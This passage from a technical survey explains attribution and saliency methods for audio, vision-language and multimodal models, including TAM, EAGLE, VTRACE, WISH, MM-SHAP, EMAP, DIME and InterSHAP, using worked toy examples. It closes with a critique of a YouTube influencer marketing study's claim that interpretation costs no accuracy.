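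A third approach returns a sound instead of a picture. *Listen to Interpret* (2022) gives the example of an alarm detector in a home full of barking, crying and background noise. Its method splits the recording into component sounds and plays back those relevant to the decision, so the owner can hear whether the detector responded to the alarm or the dog. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) instead computes a mask that keeps or suppresses each cell of the spectrogram. The spectrogram contains only strengths and lacks phase, the information about how the waves line up in time, so the method uses the original recording's phase to turn the masked spectrogram back into sound. *LMAC-TD* (2024) generates the waveform directly.

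In a user study, listeners on average preferred the explanations from *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*. Their preference is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but listeners would like a clean recording of an alarm even if the network had relied on a hum underneath it. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) reports that most methods for audio still point to regions of a spectrogram, segments of a waveform or numerical features instead of producing audible explanations.

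### Answers written one word at a time

Up to this point each network has produced one score per input. A vision-language model that writes a caption produces a series of predictions. At step t it computes

p(yₜ | image, prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

for every token yₜ that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each word of the answer therefore needs its own map, and the earlier words are part of the evidence for it. In an example from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, a model writes "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves". By the time it reaches "bananas", the text already says "banana tree with green", which makes "bananas" a likely next word with or without the picture.

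When part of the image is hidden, the model may write a different caption in which "bananas" never appears. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* that this invalidates tests based on changing the input. They instead judge maps by their overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, which they acknowledge measures plausibility. The alternative is to keep the original text fixed and measure only how the probability of the original word changes. This gives a well-defined number but misses part of the image's influence. If the picture led the model to write "banana tree", and those words then led to "bananas", the words will still have that effect when the tree is hidden.

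The method of Li and colleagues, TAM, starts from the model's last layer. That layer has a vector for every image patch, and the model has a list of weights for every word in its vocabulary, which it uses to score the word as the next one. Multiplying a patch's vector by the weights for "fork" gives the patch's raw score for "fork". These raw maps turn out to leak. In a caption that mentions a plate before a fork, the map for "fork" lights up the plate as well. TAM therefore averages the maps of all earlier words, giving more weight to words that are closely related to "fork", and subtracts the result:

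map = (A − sE)⁺

The method computes (A − sE)⁺, where A is the raw map, E is the average of the earlier maps, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. The scale s is chosen to make sE as similar as possible to A. Suppose the fork and plate patches score 4 and 3 in A, and 1 and 3 in E. Then s = (4 × 1 + 3 × 3)/(1² + 3²) = 1.3. Subtraction leaves 2.7 for the fork and −0.9 for the plate, which is set to 0. A filter also removes isolated bright specks.

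On one set of captioned photos, these steps raised the overlap with object outlines from 21.23% to 27.37%. The subtraction removes whatever the maps have in common, so if the model identified a blurry fork partly because it lay beside a plate, TAM would delete that evidence. Li and colleagues describe the subtraction as an estimate of causal influence, although it involves no intervention on the model. The method also depends on how a model organises its last layer. Chen and colleagues found that the brightest point of TAM's map fell inside the box around the named object 54% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, but only 18% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, an older model.

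### Searching for the regions that matter

EAGLE, the method of Chen and colleagues, ignores the model's internals and tests sets of image regions. With the text held fixed, it gives a set S the score

F(S) = p(word | only S visible) + 1 − p(word | S hidden)

The first term is high if the set is sufficient for the word, and the rest is high if the set is necessary. There are too many sets to try them all, so EAGLE searches greedily. It scores each region alone and keeps the best, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining region gives the highest-scoring set, until it has ranked them all. For 64 regions, it scores 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 sets, each with one run where only the set is visible and one where it is hidden.

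EAGLE's search is slow, taking about 436 seconds to explain one word on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, compared with 5 seconds for TAM. But EAGLE's brightest point fell inside the correct box 78% of the time on that model and 81% on LLaVA-1.5. The search can also explain mistakes, by looking for the parts of an image that prevent the right answer. In one photo, a model failed to notice a spoon that lay partly under a fork. EAGLE singled out the head of the fork, and when Chen and colleagues removed it from the image, the model recognised the spoon.

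A greedy search can miss regions that matter only in combination, since it never revisits an early choice. Gu and colleagues instead sample many fixed-size sets of regions, keep the best, and favour the regions that recur in them when sampling again. They tested the resulting sets on questions that prompt models to report objects that aren't there. A single mask corrected the answer in 94.44% of cases for one model and 96.00% for another.

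### Evidence that passes through the reasoning

Many vision-language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so parts of an image can influence the answer indirectly, through many paths in that reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a saliency map can miss by ignoring these paths. In one example, an officer's cap is the decisive clue, and the model's reasoning includes words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranks 164th among 176 image patches by direct influence on the target output alone, 51st by the strongest single path through the reasoning, and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

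Their method, VTRACE, first estimates the direct influence W of every token on every later one. This number is large when the information that the earlier token sends through the attention components points in the same direction as their total update to the later token. VTRACE then adds up the paths of every length:

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

W² contains the paths with one intermediate stop, W³ contains those with two, and γ sets the weight given to longer paths. For example, let γ = 1 and let a patch showing the cap have a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer and 0.5 on both "wearing" and "badge". Each of these has an influence of 0.4 on the answer. The direct path then gives 0.1 and the strongest single path gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, but all the paths together give 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5.

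Yuan and colleagues found a second distortion when they ranked image patches and words in a single list. One model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but two earlier methods put no image patches among the ten most important tokens, which included answer letters and punctuation. To correct for this, VTRACE estimates each modality's effect on the response by replacing all the image tokens, all the text tokens, or both with the model's padding token, which has no content. It then rescales the image scores to match those estimates. After rescaling, seven of the top ten tokens were image patches.

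The path sums improve VTRACE's results much more than the rescaling does. Yuan and colleagues restored hidden tokens in order of importance and tracked how quickly the original response became likely again. Their recovery score fell from 0.610 to 0.470 without the indirect paths, but only to 0.602 without the rescaling. However, VTRACE only describes routes through the model. Like attention rollout, it leaves out the processing between attention components, and like Grad-CAM, it discards negative contributions.

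### Choosing heads, and a map for "a"

WISH, the method of Wahba and colleagues, looks for the attention heads that contributed to a word before it draws any map. The direct way to find them is attention knockout, which blocks one head from reading chosen image patches and measures how far the word's score falls. That would take a separate computation for every head and every word, so WISH estimates the fall from gradients:

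Δ ≈ Σ Aⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ Aⱼ)

The sums run over the blocked patches. Aⱼ is the head's attention weight on patch j, Gⱼ is the gradient of the word's score with respect to that weight, and Ḡ is the attention-weighted average of the gradient over all positions the head attends to. The formula subtracts Ḡ and divides by the remaining attention because a blocked head spreads its attention over the other positions.

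Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to a patch of sheep, 0.2 to grass and 0.3 to the text, with gradients of 2, 1 and 0. The weighted average gradient is 1.2, so blocking the sheep patch should lower the score by 0.5 × (2 − 1.2)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the score depends linearly on the weights, recomputing it gives the same answer, because the remaining weights grow to 0.4 and 0.6 and the weighted average gradient falls from 1.2 to 0.4. The relation isn't linear in real models, but the estimates ranked the heads in almost the same order as actual knockouts did.

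WISH scores each head by blocking only the patches that support the word. It then sorts the heads and cuts the list where the scores stop falling steeply. For the word "sheep" in one caption, this left 71 of the model's 1,024 heads. WISH builds the map from the gradients of the selected heads and filters out isolated specks.

In one of two datasets, blocking WISH's selected heads from the whole image reduced the probability of object words to roughly 41–81% of its original value, depending on the model. Blocking random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Wahba and colleagues also selected heads whose maps or attention best matched the object's true outline. These heads had at most 37% of the effect of WISH's, so a head can produce a map that closely matches the object and still have little effect on the word's probability.

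The saliency map for a function word such as "a" can highlight an object before the model names it. In a caption that ends "leads a horse", the map for "a" already highlights the horse. Wahba and colleagues call this look-ahead grounding. To test it, they covered the image regions that a function word's map ranked highest and measured the effect on the noun it introduced. This hurt the model's prediction of the noun more than covering the regions for other function words in the same caption. Across 2,984 nouns, WISH's maps scored 0.52 on this measure and Grad-CAM's scored 0.35, where zero would mean no special link between a function word's map and its noun. The horse example is tidier than the average map, whose overlap with the coming object exceeded its overlap with other objects by only 2.68 percentage points. That average also includes numerals such as "three", which depend on the picture.

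Even so, the result undermines one way of grading maps. Li and colleagues treat words such as "is", "and" and "the" as having no visual content, and count any bright area in the maps for those words as an error. If a model already uses the horse in the image when it writes "a", a blank map for "a" would be wrong but would still get a perfect score.

### What an outsider can use

Companies that sell access to a closed model usually keep its weights private, so only they can run most of these methods on it. TAM needs the last layer's vectors and the weights for each word, VTRACE needs attention weights and internal vectors from every layer, and WISH needs attention weights and their gradients. Researchers can run all three on models with published weights.

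EAGLE and the sampling method of Gu and colleagues change the input and need only the probability of a chosen word from the model. EAGLE also requires the earlier words of the answer to stay fixed. Chen and colleagues tested it on open models, where both are easy to arrange. On a closed model, both methods need the provider's interface to return these probabilities, and EAGLE also needs it to accept a partly written answer. If the interface returns only finished text, an outsider can still hide a region, ask the same question many times and count how often the answer changes, but doing this for thousands of sets of regions would rarely be affordable. Methods that need fewer queries, such as AnswerMap with its strips, are more realistic. Running TAM or WISH on a similar open model costs even less, but the map explains the open model, and two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

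## How much does each modality contribute, and do they work together?

Two models can give the same answer for opposite reasons and still get identical scores from some of the most carefully justified attribution methods. Let t, v and a stand for text, visual input and audio, each 1 if it contains evidence of a complaint and 0 if it doesn't. Model A computes

f = tv + 0.5a

and Model B computes

f = t + v − tv + 0.5a

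In Model A, the text and the image add one point only when both are present, as when "look at this beauty" appears over a picture of a cracked kettle. In Model B, either one alone is enough to add the point, as when the reviewer says that the kettle leaks and the frames show the puddle. The audio adds half a point in both models. With all three present, Model A gives 1 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and Model B gives 1 + 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

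Removing the text from Model A lowers the output by 1, to 0.5. Removing it from Model B leaves 0 + 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is no drop. In each model, removing the image has the same effect as removing the text, and removing the audio lowers the output by 0.5. Occlusion therefore distinguishes the models, but its scores are hard to interpret on their own. Model A's scores add up to 2.5, more than its whole output of 1.5. In Model B, the text and the image each score 0, as if the model ignored them, although removing both would lower the output by 1.

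Shapley values average each input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. In Model A, the text contributes 0 if it is added before the image and 1 if it is added after, and in Model B these values are swapped. Each case makes up half of the orders, so the text and the image each get 0.5 in both models. Integrated gradients give the same result. At a fraction α of the way along the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the gradient for the text is α in Model A and 1 − α in Model B, and both average 0.5 over the whole line.

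To tell the models apart, one can compute the second difference, which compares the joint effect of two inputs with their separate effects:

f(both) − f(text only) − f(image only) + f(neither)

The second difference is zero if the inputs' effects add up, positive if the inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and negative if their effects overlap. Without audio, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for Model A and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for Model B. Adding the audio changes all four terms by 0.5, so the changes cancel out.

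| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion of t, v, a | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| Shapley values of t, v, a | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients of t, v, a | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Second difference of t and v | +1 | −1 |

If an image fails to load, Model A loses most of its score while Model B loses nothing. Nobody could have predicted this difference from three scores of 0.5.

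### Shares of a prediction

A common way to measure a modality's importance is to remove it and see how far accuracy falls. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) point out in *MM-SHAP* that this test misses the image's influence when a model uses it but answers wrongly, because the answer may be just as wrong without the image. The test also fails when the task is to decide whether a caption matches a photo. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat beside a photo of a dog will probably reject it beside a blank image too, so the photo appears not to matter.

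MM-SHAP avoids accuracy altogether. It computes a Shapley value φ for every text token and every image patch, and defines the text share as

Σ|φ| over text / (Σ|φ| over text + Σ|φ| over image)

The image accounts for the remaining share. To hide parts of the input, Parcalabescu and Frank replace text tokens with a mask token and set image patches to zero. They divide the image into about as many patches as there are tokens, usually 16, and estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of masked inputs.

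They applied this to six models that match images with captions. One test used a benchmark that pairs each correct caption with a slightly wrong one. For the correct captions, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, which encodes the image and the caption separately and then compares them. It was 41.9% for LXMERT, which mixes the two in its layers, and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies had disagreed about which modality such models favour, and these results suggest that it depends on the model. It also depends on the input, as LXMERT's text share was 35.5% for photos with their own captions and 62.8% for photos with random ones.

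An even split between modalities is not evidence that they work together. MM-SHAP gives each input a share of one third in both model A and model B, because the Shapley values it starts from are the same for both models.

Taking absolute values loses more information. Parcalabescu and Frank drop the signs to measure whether a token had an effect, regardless of direction. But if "great" gets −2, "leaks" gets +2 and a sigh gets +1, the text share is 4/5, or 80%, even though the two words cancel out and the net change comes from the sigh. The shares also depend on how finely one divides the input. A word with an attribution of +1 counts as 1, but if its two halves get +3 and −2, they count as 5. The original Shapley values add up to the change in output, but the shares are not fractions of that change.

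*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024), a later study of models that write answers, found that text contributed more than images in every model and task tested. Images contributed more when the models explained an answer than when they gave one.

### Music and noisy speech

*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) uses the same shares to measure how much language models with audio input rely on the music they answer questions about. Other researchers had replaced the recordings in MuChoMusic, a multiple-choice test, with noise or silence and found that accuracy hardly changed, which raised doubt that the models used the music. Morais and Fuentes studied Qwen-Audio and MU-LLaMA, the best and second-worst models on that test. They kept each model's original answer fixed, masked words of the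 question or silenced short stretches of the recording, and measured how the scores of the answer's tokens changed.

Qwen-Audio answered 47% of the questions correctly with an audio share of 21%, while MU-LLaMA answered 32% correctly with an audio share of 47%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the audio share didn't differ between right and wrong answers either. The test is probably part of the explanation. Morais and Fuentes cite work in which language models without any audio did as well on it, because ruling out two unrelated options leaves a 50% chance of guessing right. When they asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips instead, its audio share rose to 73%.

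Even a low audio share can include decisive evidence. When asked which sound effect occurs in a piece, Qwen-Audio answered that it was a bell. The positive attributions for the word "bell" were strong when the bell rang, though a piano note elsewhere also scored highly for no obvious reason. MU-LLaMA's 47% audio share looks more balanced, but its negative attributions were as strong as its positive ones, so a good part of that share came from sound that counted against its answers.

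Speech recognition allows a more controlled experiment, because researchers can degrade one modality by a known amount. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, studied six systems that transcribe speech from sound and from video of the speaker's lips. They played the systems TED talks with increasing background babble, up to ten times the power of the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels). For each transcribed token, they set random selections of audio and video features to zero and measured the change in the token's log-probability.

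In most of the systems, the audio share fell from 63–73% for clean speech to 39–46% in the worst noise. One system, Auto-AVSR, stayed near 57% throughout, which Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute to a component that combines sound and video with fixed weights, however noisy the sound is. They conclude that the systems have a persistent bias towards audio, because one would expect them to rely almost entirely on the lips in such noise. This conclusion is less secure because the shares are calculated from absolute values. Noisy sound that makes the transcribed word less likely raises the audio share just as much as sound that supports it, so a share of 40% doesn't show that the systems got 40% of their useful evidence from the audio.

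On clean speech, removing the video barely raised the error rate, yet the video's share was around a third. As with Model B, this may be because a Shapley value also credits the video for what it adds when the audio is missing. The two measurements also use different quantities, since the error rate counts wrong words and the video's share tracks probabilities.

Training can affect a model's audio share as much as noise does. In the worst noise, the version of Whisper-Flamingo that transcribed BBC broadcasts had an audio share of 88%, compared with 40% for the version tested on TED talks. Cappellazzo and colleagues think this is probably because the BBC version's video encoder was trained on TED talks and not on the BBC recordings.

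### The best sum of separate effects

Researchers can also test for interaction between modalities by removing it. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) introduced EMAP, which replaces a model's scores with their closest approximation as a sum of a text effect and an image effect. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model didn't need interaction to reach that accuracy on that dataset.

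For N pairs of text and image, EMAP runs the model on all N² combinations, including texts with images they never belonged to. The replacement score for pair i is

f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + (1/N) Σⱼ f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − μ

The sums give this text's average score across all images and this image's average score across all texts, and μ is the average over all combinations. Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of separate text and image effects approximates the model's scores over these N² combinations with lower squared error. But many of the combinations would never occur in practice, and the model's scores for them may mean little.

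EMAP cut LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, two visual question-answering datasets whose designers had tried to make both modalities necessary. Hessel and Lee then applied EMAP to seven tasks using social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet or the intention behind an Instagram post. In six of them, accuracy hardly changed. In one sentiment task, a model capable of interaction reached 80.9%, and it still reached 80.7% after EMAP removed all interaction between text and images. Interaction therefore explained little of the model's lead over a simple linear model, which reached 76.1%, although many researchers would have taken that lead as evidence that the model had learned how text and images combine.

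These results are for models from 2020, and they are limited evidence of what the models computed. Take Model A without its audio term, and suppose that all four combinations of text and image are equally common. When both are present, the average score is 0.5 for the text, 0.5 for the image and 0.25 overall, so EMAP gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. It gives 0.25 when only one is present and −0.25 when neither is. If a score above 0.5 means "complaint", the replacement classifies all four cases exactly as Model A does, even though Model A only multiplies text by image.

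Hessel and Lee find that additive models can represent 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one binary text feature and one binary image feature. The two exceptions test whether the features differ and whether they agree. With three features per modality, they sampled more than 5 million random logical functions and found none that an additive model could represent perfectly. So additive models can't do most kinds of reasoning across modalities, but some datasets don't require it.

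### Separate maps for separate effects

EMAP discards the part of a model's output that a sum of single-modality functions can't reproduce. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) explains that part too. It splits a model into the additive part f̂ and the interaction part f − f̂, then runs LIME on each, varying one modality at a time. For text and images, this gives four maps instead of two.

In one example, LXMERT correctly answers "glass" when asked what a table is made of. The ordinary LIME map highlights parts of the table and a glass bottle, so it doesn't show whether the model identified the right object. The map of the image's separate effect covers the bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which make "glass" a likely answer to almost any question about materials. The interaction map covers only the table. Separate maps can also distinguish a successful step from an error, which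 a single map would mix together. In another example, the interaction map highlights the right object, a baseball bat, but the model answers "glove" because the separate effect of the question's wording outweighs the interaction.

To check the method against known answers, Lyu and colleagues trained a network on pairs of random vectors. The correct output depended on the sum of all their entries, which is additive, and on their dot product, which is an interaction. Each map had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the part it was meant to show and almost zero with the other. Plain LIME blended the two parts, so its correlation with each was between 0.63 and 0.70.

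In another check, they changed the question about an image and found that the map of the image's separate effect stayed almost the same, while the interaction map changed considerably. The separate effect is an average over many questions, so changing one could hardly have affected it. The result therefore confirms that the averaging worked on a sample of realistic size, but it doesn't show that the model computes its answer in these two parts.

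The split between separate effects and interaction depends on the reference input. For Model A with text and image present, the remainder after EMAP is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while the second difference is 1, because EMAP compares the input with the average input and the second difference compares it with an absent one. DIME also takes a lot of computation. With three modalities the number of combinations grows to N³, and Lyu and colleagues tested only pairs.

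### Measuring the interaction itself

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) condenses second differences into one percentage, called InterSHAP. It divides a prediction into separate effects and interactions, then reports the interactions' share of their total size, ignoring signs. In Model A the separate effects are 0, 0 and 0.5 and the interaction is 1, which gives 1/1.5, or 67%. In Model B the separate effects are 1, 1 and 0.5 and the interaction is −1, which gives 1/3.5, or 29%. The scores differ because the separate effects are larger in Model B, and they don't show that the interaction is positive in one model and negative in the other.

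On artificial data, the InterSHAP score was 0% for a function that used only one modality and 99.7% for one that needed both. It was 58% for a network trained on random data with nothing to learn, so a high score doesn't mean the interaction is useful. To score a whole dataset, Wenderoth and colleagues average the signed interactions, then take the absolute value. A model whose modalities reinforce each other in half the cases and overlap equally strongly in the other half would therefore score zero.

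In several recent applications the interaction share is small. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) trained four networks to predict brain tumour patients' survival from tissue images and gene activity, using data from 575 patients. The interaction share was between 3.0% and 4.8%, even in a network that multiplies image features by gene features. The network with the highest share was the worst predictor. Their printed formula counts each interaction once, whereas Wenderoth and colleagues count it twice, but the shares would still be below 10% if doubled.

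The choice of baseline had a larger effect than the choice of network. For one network, the share was 3.03% when Swift and colleagues replaced a missing modality with its dataset average, and 12.13% with zeros. They suspect that high scores elsewhere may come from the same artefact.

*Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a training method that rewards interaction between modalities. The method raised the share of interaction from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour detection dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital data. A more concrete sign that modalities work together is a correct answer that neither could have produced alone. *MSCR* (2026) reports InterSHAP and also counts such cases, where separate audio and video predictors are both wrong but the combined model is right.

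A percentage for a whole modality doesn't show which words interacted with which parts of the image. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, estimate these interactions for models such as CLIP. They hide random sets of words and patches, then fit a formula with one number for each word or patch and one for each pair. An image of 196 patches with a caption of 30 tokens has 25,425 pairs, so they compute only the most promising ones.

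They also show how to combine the pair effects into an ordinary saliency map. Each part's score is its own effect plus p times the sum of its pair effects, where p is the probability that a part stays visible. In Model A, the text's own effect is 0 and its pair effect is 1, so the text scores p. In Model B, these values are 1 and −1, so the text scores 1 − p. At p = 0.5 the two models get the same map again, but at p = 0.9 the text scores 0.9 in Model A and 0.1 in Model B. As p approaches 1, the scores approach those of occlusion.

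*MultiSHAP* (2025) arranges the pair effects in a grid of image patches against words and computes how much of the total interaction is positive. It describes models with mostly negative interactions as dominated by suppression. Model B is a counterexample. Its interaction is negative only because the text and the image supply the same evidence, and neither suppresses the other.

### Silence, black frames and swapped soundtracks

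This redundancy also makes attributions harder to check by experiment. In *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) had nine audio-visual language models caption 300 videos. Their method, MALT, traces a generated word's score backwards through the model, with the attention weights held at their observed values. It assigns a signed contribution to each position that attention reads from, then adds these up separately for the video, the audio, the prompt and the caption's earlier words. A further term covers contributions from elsewhere, such as fixed parameters. The parts add up to the word's score almost exactly, but Cascone and colleagues note that this doesn't make them faithful, and that an earlier word may carry information that came from a sound.

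The video contributed more than the audio in every model. The audio's share was larger for words that describe a sound, such as "crying", than for words that name its source, such as "baby". In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, for example, the audio's share was 9% for sound words and 5% for source words.

Cascone and colleagues then replaced the audio with silence or the video with black frames, kept the caption fixed and recorded how each word's score changed. Removing a modality should lower the score if its contribution is positive and raise it if its contribution is negative. For video, this held for 88–94% of the words in six models and 59–77% in the other three. For audio, it held for 81–91% in three models but only 48% in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which is no better than chance.

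In that model, silence reduced the audio's contribution to source words by 0.66 points on average. At the same time the video's contribution grew by 0.69, and the total hardly moved. As in Model B, removing one input had little effect because the other made up for it. Cascone and colleagues therefore also computed a Shapley value with the two modalities as the only players:

φ(audio) = ½[f(audio, video) − f(video)] + ½[f(audio) − f(neither)]

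The last bracket measures the audio's effect when there is no video to compensate for the missing audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the signs matched this reference for 95% of the words.

The same correction didn't help with MiniCPM-o 4.5, where the signs matched for only 31%. Replacing both modalities with silence and black frames raised the median score of the original words from 106.75 to 129.38, which is hard to explain if these replacements only remove evidence. The disagreement may therefore be due more to the replacements than to MALT.

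Cascone and colleagues swapped soundtracks within 25 pairs of video clips, so that a model might see a dog and hear a siren. This avoids artificially removing the sound or the picture. When Qwen2.5-Omni 3B mentioned the event on the soundtrack, the audio contributed 5.90 points to those words on average and the video 0.00. When it mentioned the event on screen, the video contributed 8.32 points and the audio 0.19. The audio also contributed more than the video to mentions of heard events in the five other models that mentioned them often enough to analyse.

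The models varied widely in how often they mentioned the sound. Ola-7B wrote only about the heard event in 17 of 46 swaps, while both versions of video-SALMONN 2 Pro wrote only about the seen event in 39 of 50. MALT can't explain such omissions directly, because it starts from the words a model wrote.

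## Where does the claim of interpretation without lost accuracy come from?

An unusually explicit version of the claim comes from *Video Influencers*, a marketing paper by Rajaram and Manchanda (2020). They predicted viewers' responses to YouTube videos from text, sound and images, then used attention weights and gradients to find which parts of the videos mattered to the predictions. They write that this approach "avoids making a trade-off between interpretability and predictive ability".

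Rajaram and Manchanda saw a trade-off between two kinds of model. Marketing researchers could pick features by hand, such as the number of times a video names a brand, and see how each one affected the prediction. Or they could let a deep network learn its own features from the raw data, which tended to predict better but didn't show how each feature affected the prediction. Rajaram and Manchanda proposed to train the deep network and interpret it afterwards.

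### Predicting how viewers respond

Influencers earn money by promoting brands to their online audience. Rajaram and Manchanda selected 33 of them, three from each of 11 product categories such as beauty, gaming and travel, and drew 50 videos per influencer at random. After they dropped videos with likes, dislikes or comments switched off, 1,620 remained.

They predicted five outcomes: views, comments per view, likes per view, likes per dislike, and the sentiment of the comments. To measure sentiment, they used Google's language software to score up to 25 of each video's top comments from −1 to +1, then averaged the scores. They split the videos at the median of 0.34 into "positive" and "not positive", so guessing would be right about half the time.

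Each kind of input had its own network. BERT, a transformer trained on books and Wikipedia, processed the title, the start of the description and the captions. YAMNet, which recognises 521 classes of sound such as speech and music, labelled 60 overlapping segments of the first 30 seconds, and further layers with an attention component turned the sequence of labels into a prediction. EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, processed the thumbnail and five frames from the same 30 seconds. Rajaram and Manchanda adapted these pre-trained networks to the new task with 60% of the videos, used another 20% to decide when to stop training, and kept the last 20%, or 324 videos, for testing.

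Finally, a ridge regression combined the networks' predictions with facts such as who posted the video and when. Ridge regression computes a weighted sum, and its fitting procedure discourages large weights. The table shows the root mean square errors on the test videos, measured in the natural logarithm of views, and the third column converts them into factors.

| Input | Error in log views | Error as a factor | Sentiment accuracy |
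| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | 1.66 | 5.3 | 72% |
| Description | 1.57 | 4.8 | 69% |
| Captions | 1.75 | 5.8 | 70% |
| Sound | 1.97 | 7.2 | 65% |
| Thumbnail | 3.09 | 22 | 68% |
| Five frames | 2.23 | 9.3 | 68% |
| Ridge regression on everything | 1.11 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Average or guess | 2.3 | 10 | 50% |

The title network's error of 1.66 is a difference between logarithms of view counts, so it means that a prediction is too high or too low by a factor of about 5.3. For a video with the median of 140,000 views, that would be a prediction of roughly 27,000 or 740,000. Rajaram and Manchanda translate the error into "± 5.26 views", which treats the factor as a number of views.

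Rajaram and Manchanda analysed the gradients of the thumbnail network even though it predicts views worse than a rule that gives every video the average. A gradient map could be perfectly faithful to this network and still be useless for learning what makes people click.

The ridge regression did much better, but only partly because it combined text, sound and images. For views, more than half of the total size of its coefficients belonged to other information, especially the influencer's identity, while the five frames accounted for 0.001%. Rajaram and Manchanda also chose ridge regression over six other ways of combining the predictions because it did best on these same test videos, which biases its score slightly upward.

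### From attention weights to marketing advice

The interpretation has two steps, and the study's best-known finding, about brand names in the first 30 seconds, shows how they work.

The first step tests whether a feature draws the network's attention. For each transcript, Rajaram and Manchanda took the attention weights from the token that produces the prediction to every other token, averaged over the heads in BERT's last layer. They then ran a regression to test whether brand names got more weight than other words, controlling for the word's position, the length of the text and the influencer. In the network that predicts sentiment, brand names got 36.7% more weight.

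Step two tests whether the feature is associated with a different prediction. When the transcript named a brand, the odds that the network predicted positive sentiment were 80.8% lower, or 89.1% lower with controls for the sounds and images in the video. If the odds started even, an 89.1% drop would cut the probability of a positive prediction from 50% to about 10%.

Rajaram and Manchanda keep only the associations that pass both steps. Suppose influencers who name a brand also tend to complain about its price, and the network relies on the complaint. Brand mentions would then be associated with worse predicted sentiment, but the attention should fall on the complaint, so the brand name would fail step one. Step two is also needed, because a network can attend to a word that makes no difference to its prediction. In the network that predicts comments per view, brand names in the transcript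 got 626% more attention weight, but the predictions did not differ significantly between videos that mentioned a brand and videos that didn't.

The same procedure works for sound, with attention weights on moments of speech, music or animal noise. For images, Rajaram and Manchanda used a version of Grad-CAM that keeps negative values, and averaged it over boxes that Google's software had drawn around people, clothes and other objects. Across all inputs, 29 associations passed step two. Sixteen failed step one, and one more disappeared after controls for the other modalities, leaving 12. Step two tested more than 100 associations at the 5% significance level, so chance could have produced five or six of the 29.

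Michigan Ross, the business school where both researchers worked, publicised the brand finding as a rise in "attention to the brand" and a fall in sentiment. The study measured a network's attention weights, but readers could easily take the phrase to mean viewers' attention. The finding came mostly from consumer electronics and video game brands. Rajaram and Manchanda suggest that such brands might ask influencers to drop early mentions, and then test the effect more rigorously.

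### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning behind the no-trade-off claim has four premises:

1. Networks that learn their own features from raw text, sound and images predict better than models with hand-picked features.
2. Explaining a network after training leaves its predictions unchanged.
3. Attention weights and gradients show what the network relied on.
4. Knowing what the network relied on makes it interpretable.

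If all four hold, a researcher can have the deep network's accuracy and interpretability too.

An explanation computed after training leaves the model's predictions unchanged by construction, and therefore its accuracy too. The same would be true of software that highlighted words at random. Whether saliency maps also provide interpretability depends on whether they are faithful to the model.

The premise about attention weights and gradients therefore matters most, and researchers dispute it for attention weights. The brand finding has a particular weakness because it uses only the last of BERT's 12 layers, where the position of a word such as "iPhone" also holds information from the words around it. High attention to that position may mean that the network relied on the brand or on something the influencer said about it.

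Even with faithful maps, the interpretability is limited. The 12 associations are averages over many videos, so they don't show how the network got from one transcript to "not positive". Averages may be enough for a marketer looking for ideas to test, but someone who has to check a single decision needs more.

### Which rivals lost

Rajaram and Manchanda conclude that they "do not compromise on predictive ability" because their networks beat others from the marketing literature. For text, they compared BERT with convolutional and recurrent networks, types that transformers have largely replaced. BERT's margins over the best of these were small. For titles, its error in log views was 1.66 against 1.68, and its accuracy on sentiment was 72% against 70%, a difference of six or seven videos. For captions, its error was 1.75 against 1.76, and accuracy was 70% for both. For thumbnails, they compared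 EfficientNet-B7 with a small convolutional network, whose error of 5.20 was even further above the simple average's error than EfficientNet-B7's was.

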